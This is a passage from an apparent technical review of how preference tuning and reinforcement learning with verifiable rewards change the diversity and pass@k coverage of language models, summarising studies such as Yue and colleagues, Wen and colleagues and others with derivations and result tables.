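Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

To find the maximum, define a new distribution G(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives:

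β log Z − β · KL(π, G)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is zero when π and G are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible π is G itself. Since exp(r/β) is just exp(r) raised to the power 1/β, the optimal model is:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

DPO has the same optimum.

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. Take an 80/20 preference, β = 0.1, and a reference model that gives both answers equally often. The ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 4^10 to 1, or about a million to 1. The tuned model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time and the other 0.0001% of the time. The table shows the same calculation for closer votes:

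| Raters who prefer the answer | Its share after tuning, β = 0.1 | Its share after tuning, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 98.3% | practically 100% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

Slocum and colleagues illustrate the danger with a geometry problem solvable only with coordinates. If 60% of the preferred solutions in the training data use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, the tuned model might try constructions every time and fail. This risk depends heavily on β. If the model is equally likely to use either method before tuning, it uses coordinates in 1.7% of its solutions after tuning at β = 0.1, and 128 samples have an 89% chance of including at least one such attempt. At β = 0.01, it would almost never use coordinates.

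Sharpening can also help when raters disagree at random, because favouring the majority then works like taking a vote. If raters pick the correct one of two answers only 60% of the time, the tuned model gives the correct answer 98.3% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably random.

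### Separate weights for variety and closeness

The KL penalty is the model's cross-entropy with the reference model minus the model's own entropy, so β sets the weight of both. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers, and cross-entropy is low when the model mostly gives answers that were already likely under the reference model. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can't simply raise β to get more variety, because a higher β also holds the model closer to the reference model, which matches human preferences less well.

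Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives each quantity its own weight:

average reward + α · entropy − β · cross-entropy

The optimal model is then:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. At α = 1, the model reproduces the raters' own proportions, apart from a pull towards the reference model, so an 80/20 preference stays at 80/20 if the reference model favours neither answer. The mathematics experiment used values of α far below 1, only 10% and 20% above β. At the higher value, an 80/20 preference still becomes about 100,000 to 1.

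In theory, SPL has the same effect as taking the DPO model, raising the probability of each complete answer to the power β/α, and rescaling once so that the probabilities sum to 1. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature instead rescales the probabilities at each token separately, without regard to the tokens that follow.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a model begins an answer with A 65% of the time and with B 35% of the time. B has only one possible ending. After A, the model produces a usual ending 60% of the time and each of 40 rare endings 1% of the time.

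| Answer | Original | Temperature 2, token by token | Temperature 2, whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with its usual ending | 39% | 9% | 14% |
| B | 35% | 42% | 13% |
| A with any of the 40 rare endings | 26% | 48% | 73% |

Scaling whole answers preserves the order of the two most likely answers, which scaling token by token reverses. Slocum and colleagues consider this an important advantage. But whole-answer scaling doesn't suppress unlikely text, and in this example the rare endings gain even more from it.

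In practice, SPL's text was indeed more coherent. When asked for short stories about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming her Dr. Amelia. At an ordinary sampling temperature of 1.4, its stories broke down into code fragments and non-words, while SPL with α/β = 2 varied the characters and stayed mostly readable. Keeping answers in order can't fully explain this difference. A likelier reason is that SPL learns its extra variety from pairs of readable answers, so its training never directly makes stray tokens more probable.

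### 128 attempts at each problem

For the mathematics test, Slocum and colleagues started from a Mistral-7B model that already had supervised fine-tuning on conversations. They trained it with DPO or SPL on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset covering chat and reasoning, with β = 0.1. Each trained model made 128 attempts at each of 400 problems, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from MATH.

The MATH problems were divided by the dataset's own difficulty levels, using levels 1, 3 and 5. The GSM8K problems were divided by how many samples a different model, Mistral-Instruct-7B, needed to solve each one. Problems that needed up to four samples counted as easy, 5 to 64 as medium and more than 64 as hard.

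They call their measure "best-of-N accuracy", a term that often means letting a reward model choose one answer, as in Kirk and colleagues' best-of-16 selection. Here it means coverage, as their appendix confirms with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table gives the results for 128 samples:

| Problems | DPO | DPO, temperature 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 98.8% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
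| GSM8K, medium | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% |
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% | 43.1% |
| MATH, easy | 92.8% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 86.1% |
| MATH, medium | 69.1% | 62.7% | 62.0% | 67.0% |
| MATH, hard | 28.0% | 30.6% | 29.2% | 31.9% |

Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, except on easy MATH problems, where a slightly higher temperature helped. On hard GSM8K problems, the better SPL model beat DPO by about 10 percentage points and DPO at temperature 1.1 by about 4. The SPL model needed 84 samples to match DPO's result with 128.

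On the hard GSM8K problems, greater variety clearly increased coverage. This SPL model was slightly less accurate than DPO with a single sample (1.24% compared with 1.43%), but it solved more problems in 128 attempts because its correct answers were spread over more problems.

The gain depends on the setting of α/β, however. Raising it from 1.1 to 1.2 turned SPL's lead on hard GSM8K problems into a deficit of almost six points, but improved its results on hard MATH problems. If the three difficulty groups were equal in size, each would contain about 67 problems, and a four-point lead would amount to about three problems. If the groups were weighted equally, SPL's best overall coverage on GSM8K would be 79.3%, compared with 77.6% for DPO. On MATH, DPO would lead by 63.3% to 61.6%.

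The sampling method also matters. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p sampling, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL on hard MATH problems. SPL's lead without min-p may therefore have come partly from unlikely tokens in DPO's higher-temperature samples, which min-p removes.

### The same change in the opposite direction

In *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025) split the KL penalty in the same way but used the split mostly to reduce variety. Their method, H-DPO, sets the weight on entropy as a multiple of β. A multiple of 1 gives ordinary DPO, while a smaller one makes the model's outputs less varied and a larger one makes them more varied.

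They also trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, then drew 200 samples per problem at several temperatures. On 200 GSM8K problems, multiples below 1 generally gave better coverage than DPO. On HumanEval, these multiples made almost no difference when the number of samples was large, and a multiple of 1.1 did better than DPO beyond 100 samples.

Whether more variety helps probably depends on a problem's difficulty as well as its subject. Omura and colleagues suggest that precision helps in mathematics because each problem has one correct answer, while variety helps in programming because many programs can be correct. But more variety also helped on Slocum and colleagues' hard GSM8K problems. Omura and colleagues did not separate their problems by difficulty, so a gain on the easier ones could have hidden a loss on the hardest.

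The two studies also tested different temperature ranges. In Omura and colleagues' tests, DPO's coverage on GSM8K was highest at a temperature of 0.5 for most sample counts. Slocum and colleagues' mathematics results include no temperature below 1, so they may understate how well DPO can perform, at least on easier problems.

H-DPO also raises a difficulty for the theory. Omura and colleagues used β = 0.01, at which even a 60/40 preference should become a near-certainty at the optimum. Such a model would have little variety left to remove, yet making the model sharper still improved its coverage. The trained models were evidently far from the optimum, so the formula gives the direction in which training pushes a model but is little guide to how far the model gets.

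### Comparing models before and after tuning

Both experiments compare one form of preference tuning with another. They don't measure the model's coverage before preference tuning, so they can't show that DPO lowered it.

In *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024) compared base models with their finished instruct versions on programming problems. With one sample, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite-Base solved far fewer problems than its instruct version, but it overtook the instruct version as the number of samples grew. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern for "many, but not all" of the models and benchmarks they tested.

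This comparison is direct evidence about coverage, but it also includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning, which lowered coverage on its own in the GSM8K experiments. Preference tuning may therefore have caused all, some or none of the reversal.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence that a lack of variety in approach limits finished models. They had GPT-4o mini write five short solution ideas for each of 75 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and then 25 programs for each idea. Usually either nearly all or nearly none of the programs for a given idea worked, so success depended mostly on the choice of idea, much as in the geometry example.

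They then built PlanSearch, a search method that makes the model vary its ideas. The model first lists observations about a problem. PlanSearch then prompts it with different combinations of these to get further observations, and has it turn the results into plans and then programs. With 200 attempts per problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 77.0% of LiveCodeBench using PlanSearch, compared with 60.6% using ordinary repeated sampling. The model could therefore solve many problems that it missed when it chose its approach unprompted. The experiment doesn't show that preference tuning caused the narrow choice, because a base model may also favour a few approaches.

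These studies are weak evidence that preference tuning lowers coverage. The only before-and-after comparison mixes several stages of training, and the two controlled experiments conflict on whether a DPO model needs more variety or less. A clean test would measure a supervised fine-tuned model before and after tuning it on preferences alone, using the best temperature for each model and each number of samples. The work on Olmo 3 comes closer because it separates the variety lost during DPO from the variety lost in other stages.

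### Rival explanations of the narrowing

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would reduce variety further. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observed that maximizing reward alone inevitably collapses a model's output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the collapse to reward maximization and treats the KL penalty as counteracting it. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because in Slocum and colleagues' derivation the entropy inside the KL penalty preserves variety. They attribute the loss to that entropy's weight, which is small and tied to the weight on staying close to the reference model.

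Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look for the cause in the preference data instead. They argue that people like familiar, predictable text, so raters favour the more typical of two equally good answers. Their model of the reward is:

reward = true quality + w · log π_ref(y) + noise

Here the base model's probability for an answer is a proxy for how typical the answer is, and w is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy raises π_ref to the power 1 + w/β. If w = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3. A base model that uses two equally good methods 90% and 10% of the time would then, after tuning, use them in a ratio of 729:1 instead of 9:1.

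Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated strength of the bias was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models was used to compute the probabilities. These estimates can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

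The bias looks real, but the test doesn't prove that raters like typicality for its own sake. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may also be the more typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that such effects persist as preference datasets grow.

The argument from human psychology also fits the mathematics experiments poorly. Slocum and colleagues and Omura and colleagues both used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, not people, rated the answers. GPT-4 may also prefer typical text, but that needs its own evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that in several preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, base models assigned higher probability to the higher-rated answer more often than chance. This may be because base models assign higher probability to good answers,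 so the result is only suggestive.

To counter the bias, Zhang and colleagues prompted models for several answers with a probability for each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. As with PlanSearch, much of the variety was still in the model, and a different prompt brought it out. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the bias lowers coverage.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give a more general account, which can accommodate both explanations. For any two answers, the optimal model satisfies:

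log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

Training multiplies the effect of any difference in reward by 1/β, whether the difference comes from a majority opinion or a preference for typical text. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10^43 times as likely as another that started out equally likely. Some researchers have tried to preserve variety by reversing the KL penalty, so that it measures the reference model's divergence from the trained one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the direction matters less than the size of β and of the reward differences.

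Their formula also implies that a weak penalty can make a rare method common. Suppose the reference model uses one method 100 times less often than another. At β = 0.1, the two become equally likely after tuning if the rare method's reward is higher by 0.46, which corresponds to 61% of raters preferring it. At β = 0.01, only about 51% need to prefer it. Preference tuning therefore risks losing a rare correct method mainly when raters are indifferent to it or prefer something else.

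As in reinforcement learning on correct answers, two answers with exactly equal rewards should keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model. In practice, variety can still shrink. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up writing only one of them, usually 1, which was more likely at the start. Unless the starting ratio was already extreme, the optimal model would still write both, so the training process must have contributed.

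Lanchantin and colleagues found something similar with DPO. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for random fictional people, more than 10% were named Astrid. They then trained it to favor correctly formatted descriptions over badly formatted ones, regardless of the names, cities or jobs in them. Its answers still became less varied, although the ratings reflected neither a majority opinion nor a taste for typical names. Variety fell further when the model generated new training examples during training, because those examples also became less varied.

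## Reinforcement learning with checked answers compared with the base model

Researchers often measure a model's coverage before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but seldom before and after preference tuning. They usually find that the RLVR-trained model solves more problems with one sample per problem, but that the base model catches up and often overtakes it with tens or hundreds. They disagree about how many of the base model's extra successes are lucky guesses, and about whether longer or better-designed training would remove its lead.

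*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, contained an early sign of this pattern. The researchers tested an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH before and after reinforcement learning. Majority voting became more accurate, but pass@k did not improve.

The two results are compatible. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If training changes these shares to 60% and 20%, the majority vote switches from wrong to right, but coverage with 64 samples was already close to 100%. The researchers concluded that training had promoted correct answers that were already among the model's likely ones, without adding fundamental ability. They suspected this was partly because they had reused questions from instruction tuning and sampled answers in the ordinary way.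 Their rewards came from a trained model's scores, so the method was not quite RLVR.

### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the comparison for many more models. In mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B, three Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RLVR versions of each that other groups had released. Most of the RLVR versions were trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, with a reward only for a correct final answer. None had supervised fine-tuning before RLVR, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLVR.

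The tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 samples per problem on the hardest sets and 128 on most others. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

The RLVR models were ahead with one sample on every benchmark, but the base models' coverage rose faster with more samples and eventually overtook theirs. With 128 samples, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. On AIME 2024, two of the strongest RLVR models led by nearly 30 points with one sample but fell behind with more.

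The far right of the AIME curves needs some caution because the estimate is noisiest when k equals the number of samples drawn, and one problem out of 30 is worth 3.3 points. The main evidence for a crossing is that the same pattern appears across many models and benchmarks.

The pattern also appeared in programming, where passing all the tests by luck is much less likely. Yue and colleagues compared a Qwen2.5 instruct model with a version trained by RLVR on 12,000 programming problems, using HumanEval+, MBPP+ and 279 problems from LiveCodeBench. They also used LiveCodeBench to test DeepCoder-14B, a stronger model trained from a distilled one, and separately tested a model that solves mathematics problems with images. The trends were similar, although these comparisons began with models that had already had some further training.

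### What the base model could already do

Results on individual problems show where coverage was lost. After RLVR, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved more Minerva problems nearly every time and fewer 10% or 20% of the time, but there were also more problems it never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RLVR model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a group of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23. The RLVR model failed on four of those but solved one new problem, for a total of 20.

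Yue and colleagues argue further that the RLVR models' solutions were already among those the base model was likely to write. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

Each model generated 16 responses to each of two AIME problems. The RLVR model's responses had low perplexities under the base model, similar to those of the base model's own more likely responses.

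Two problems are a small sample. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so it can hide a few improbable tokens that the solution depends on. If a 1,000-token response has a perplexity of 1.20, lowering the probability of one token to one in a million raises the perplexity only to about 1.22. The base model might therefore assign high probability to nearly every token of a solution and still almost never produce the step that makes it work.

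*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that a few tokens account for much of the gain in accuracy. On 120 AIME problems, GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin its response with "Alright" recovered 35% of that gain, and replacing some later tokens added another 5.2 percentage points. With these replacements, the base model also had higher coverage with 256 samples than the GRPO-trained model. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once a few tokens were chosen for it, and the gain in accuracy did not require the loss of coverage.

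*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model's coverage on these problems was 23.5% with one sample, 91% with 16 and 100% with 64, so training had made the model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

### Longer training, other algorithms and higher temperatures

To follow coverage during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the same collection and on 500 problems from MATH:

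| Training steps | Training problems: 1 sample | 256 samples | New problems: 1 sample | 256 samples | MATH: 1 sample | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy on the new problems and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3.2 points and reduced coverage by 4.4 points. If each step used one batch of 128 problems, the model had seen each training problem about ten times by step 150 and 29 times by step 450. Most of the loss in coverage therefore came late, during heavy repetition, when accuracy on new problems was improving little.

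The choice of algorithm made less difference. Yue and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO, ReMax, RLOO, Reinforce++ and DAPO. Accuracy on the new problems ranged from 23.8% to 28.1%, and coverage with 256 samples ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six trained models matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1% coverage, and all six exceeded its coverage on MATH. The base model therefore does not always lead at 256 samples, at least early in training.

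For all six algorithms, the share of problems the trained model solved on the first attempt was more than 40 points below the share the base model solved within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of how much RLVR could still improve without adding any new ability.

They also varied three other settings:

- Drawing 32 training samples per problem instead of 8 raised coverage slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. This run stopped after 220 steps because of its cost, so its lower accuracy partly reflects shorter training.
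- Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 left accuracy about the same but greatly reduced coverage with 128 samples. As in Kirk and colleagues' summaries, a term meant to keep the model close to its starting point did not preserve variety.
- Raising the RLVR model's temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's improved coverage slightly, but not enough to catch up.

The temperature test suggests that only part of the gap comes from using a fixed temperature, which could have put the more confident RLVR model at a disadvantage.

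### Learning from a stronger model

Yue and colleagues tested distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RLVR and another trained on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Unlike the RLVR version, the distilled model had coverage well above the base model's at every number of samples tested.

A likely reason is that RLVR can reinforce only solutions the model itself writes, while distillation can supply ones it would almost never write. The result is consistent with the loss of coverage from fine-tuning on GSM8K, because imitation can narrow a model's answers and still raise coverage if the examples teach it to solve enough new problems.

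*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) repeated the RLVR half of the comparison by training Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 MATH problems. Accuracy rose, but coverage with many samples stayed the same or fell.

The comparison between the two training methods is uneven, however, because the distilled model benefited from the training of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model that had itself learned through reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a small model's coverage can grow considerably when it has a good teacher, but it provides little evidence about what reinforcement learning can achieve in the teacher.

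### Are the base model's extra successes lucky guesses?

AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. A model does not guess uniformly, but it can still reach the right answer by luck, so a correct answer among a thousand samples is weak evidence of a correct solution.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those solved in fewer than 5% of samples. The counts show how many problems had at least one valid solution:

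| Problems | Base or starting model | RLVR model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, after filtering | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

For AIME, they removed problems that looked easy to guess. They asked the 7-billion-parameter base model for answers without any reasoning and discarded problems it got right occasionally, but less than 5% of the time. The curves on the remaining 18 of the 30 problems followed a similar pattern.

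The hand checks make it unlikely that guessing explains all the base model's successes. But on AIME, the two models' counts of problems with a clearly valid solution differ by only one, which is too little to establish that the base model would still lead if only solutions with valid reasoning counted.

Judging whether reasoning is valid is also harder than it appears from the table. As an example of correct reasoning, Yue and colleagues print the base model's solution to a problem about how many residents of a town own all of four items. The solution uses the right formula but makes two addition errors. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel when it subtracts the second total from the first, so the solution still reaches the correct answer, 73. A strict judge would reject this solution, but a lenient one might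 say that the model understood the problem.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, applied such a check to many more solutions. They counted a sample as correct only if its final answer and its reasoning were both correct, and computed pass@k with the usual estimator. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR version of it, on five mathematics benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgements by hand.

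With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RLVR model and sometimes passed it, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RLVR model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the base model's training data cutoff, so the base model could not have memorized its answers.

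The other benchmarks gave less support. On MATH and AMC 2023, the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts, which left little room for a difference. On Minerva, RLVR brought no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this was because the training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes physics and other forms of answer. Yue and colleagues reported the base model's nine-point lead on Minerva, so checking the reasoning does not remove all the evidence against RLVR.

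The judge could have caused the base model's deficit by rejecting sound but untidy solutions. Wen and colleagues require reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and a base model that has never been trained to set out its work may skip steps. Accepting flawed solutions can't explain the deficit, because that error would mostly help the base model, which more often reaches right answers by bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues tried three rules for combining the judgements, and the RLVR model scored well even under the strictest. Their evidence still comes mainly from one trained model and two sets of 30 problems.

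They also explain why a reward for correct answers should improve reasoning at all. Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions to a problem have correct reasoning, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

Correct reasoning earns 0.64 more than this average and flawed reasoning earns 0.16 less, so GRPO makes correct reasoning more common. Wen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever correct reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer.

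This holds for flawed reasoning as a whole, but not for every flawed method. A faulty shortcut with a 0.6 probability of giving the right answer also does better than the average of 0.26, so training reinforces it too. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. The theorem also applies only to the training problems, so it does not guarantee better reasoning or coverage on others.

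Programs offer a cleaner test because they are hard to guess. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter fine-tuned model before and after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, the gain from reinforcement learning shrank from 8.3% with eight samples to 1.2% with 128. The paper attributes this to the small range of possible answers. On a recent version of LiveCodeBench, the gain was still 5% with 128 samples.

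This supports the guessing explanation, but Yue and colleagues also found crossing curves in programming. The two results may differ because of the starting models, the training data or the number of samples, since a lead at 128 samples can disappear with more samples.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

The threshold measure that Dragoi and colleagues propose avoids judging the reasoning. They write G(τ) for the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of samples is correct, and show that ordinary coverage is a weighted average of these shares:

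coverage with k samples = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · G(τ) dτ

This holds because a problem with success rate p counts towards G(τ) for every threshold τ up to p, and integrating the weights from 0 to p gives the familiar 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With one sample, all thresholds have equal weight and the result is ordinary accuracy. With 256 samples, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%, so coverage at large k depends almost entirely on whether a model ever solves a problem rather than how reliably it does so. The formula also means that if one model has the higher G(τ) at every threshold, its pass@k can't be lower for any k. If two pass@k curves cross, each model must therefore have the higher G(τ) at some threshold.

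Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on generated mathematics problems and tested it on related but unfamiliar ones. The table gives averages over five kinds of problem. KL-Cov is a form of RLVR that limits updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy.

| | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least 20% of the time | Problems solved at least 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
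| Starting model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Before RLVR, the model solved hardly any problems reliably, but it still had by far the highest pass@k on unfamiliar probability problems with very large numbers of samples. This lead came from problems it solved very rarely. Its score stayed high at thresholds below 1% but had dropped sharply by 2.5%.

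A threshold excludes both lucky guesses and rare valid solutions, so it doesn't settle whether RLVR reduces the set of solutions a model can find. A user with a good verifier would have reason to care about the problems that a 2.5% threshold leaves out.

### Longer training on more varied problems

In 2025, Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued in *ProRL* that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered too few subjects. Later papers describe the *ProRL* results in different ways. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) lists them as evidence that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its starting point. According to Wen and colleagues, *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged some loss of coverage. Dragoi and colleagues cite it as showing that coverage can grow or shrink depending on the subject.

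A companion study, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), describes this kind of training in detail. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for about 16,000 GPU hours, using about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following.

Several measures kept the model's answers from narrowing too early. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.2, skipped problems that the model always or never solved, and let the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further in each update than GRPO normally allows. They also used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001, a tenth of the weight in Yue and colleagues' test. This penalty increasingly held back learning as the model moved away from its reference, so the researchers replaced the reference several times with a recent copy of the model and restarted the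 optimizer.

Accuracy rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format, because the original model put its answers in the wrong kind of markers even on easy tasks. The study reports average scores but not coverage. It therefore shows that training can keep improving accuracy for a long time, but not that the model can solve more problems when given many attempts.

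Yue and colleagues found that coverage fell with longer training, but they used 2,000 problems, compared with 136,000 here. The variety of problems may matter more than the number of steps. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) supports this with a simplified artificial model of problem solving. Reinforcement learning mostly made the model carry out known steps more reliably. Where it also raised coverage, a larger and more diverse training set increased the gain considerably, although coverage still levelled off below 100%.

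Ordinary RLVR may also add some abilities while it removes others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems that had been solvable stopped being so, and total coverage fell.

### A few solutions to the hardest problems

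GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all the samples fail. If p is the model's success rate and G the number of samples in a group, the chance of getting both a success and a failure is:

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight samples, the chance of at least one correct answer is 0.8% for a problem the model solves 0.1% of the time and 34% for one it solves 5% of the time. A small amount of help could therefore make a useless problem useful for training.

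Cai, Fang and colleagues built a training method on this idea in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). They trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. Each round began with up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find which ones the model solved easily, rarely or never. They then fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model had written for problems in the last two groups. Finally, they ran GRPO on problems with a range of difficulties, chosen to include hard ones while leaving enough successes to learn from.

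Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 500 MATH problems, coverage with 256 samples was 9.8 percentage points higher than the starting models'. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points on average, but with large differences between models. The results on MATH show the range:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
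| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6% | 55.4% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 78.2% | 84.2% | 85.6% |

The starting models left 538 test problems unsolved, counting each model separately. After the curriculum, they solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had solved before. Some of the 226 were probably due to luck, because a model that fails 256 times may still have a small chance of success. The counts also don't fully match the paper's coverage rates. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Cai and colleagues count 86 unsolved problems before training, but the rates imply about 53.

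The starting scores raise a more serious doubt. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 15.2% of the MATH problems with one sample. Wen and colleagues relied on this model to judge solutions to competition problems, so the low score probably reflects the answer format or a length limit more than mathematical ability. Kopiczko and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that training the model to finish its answers properly would raise coverage without any new reasoning. Ordinary RLVR also raised this model's coverage on MATH by six points.

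The method combines RLVR with a teacher's solutions in every round. Cai and colleagues did not report a model trained only on those solutions, so their results don't show how much the teacher and reinforcement learning each contributed. The results fit well with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, and suggest that a few dozen well-chosen solutions may provide some of the benefit of a large collection. Other researchers have tried to preserve coverage by changing the reward.

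### From 32 billion parameters to the training runs of 2026

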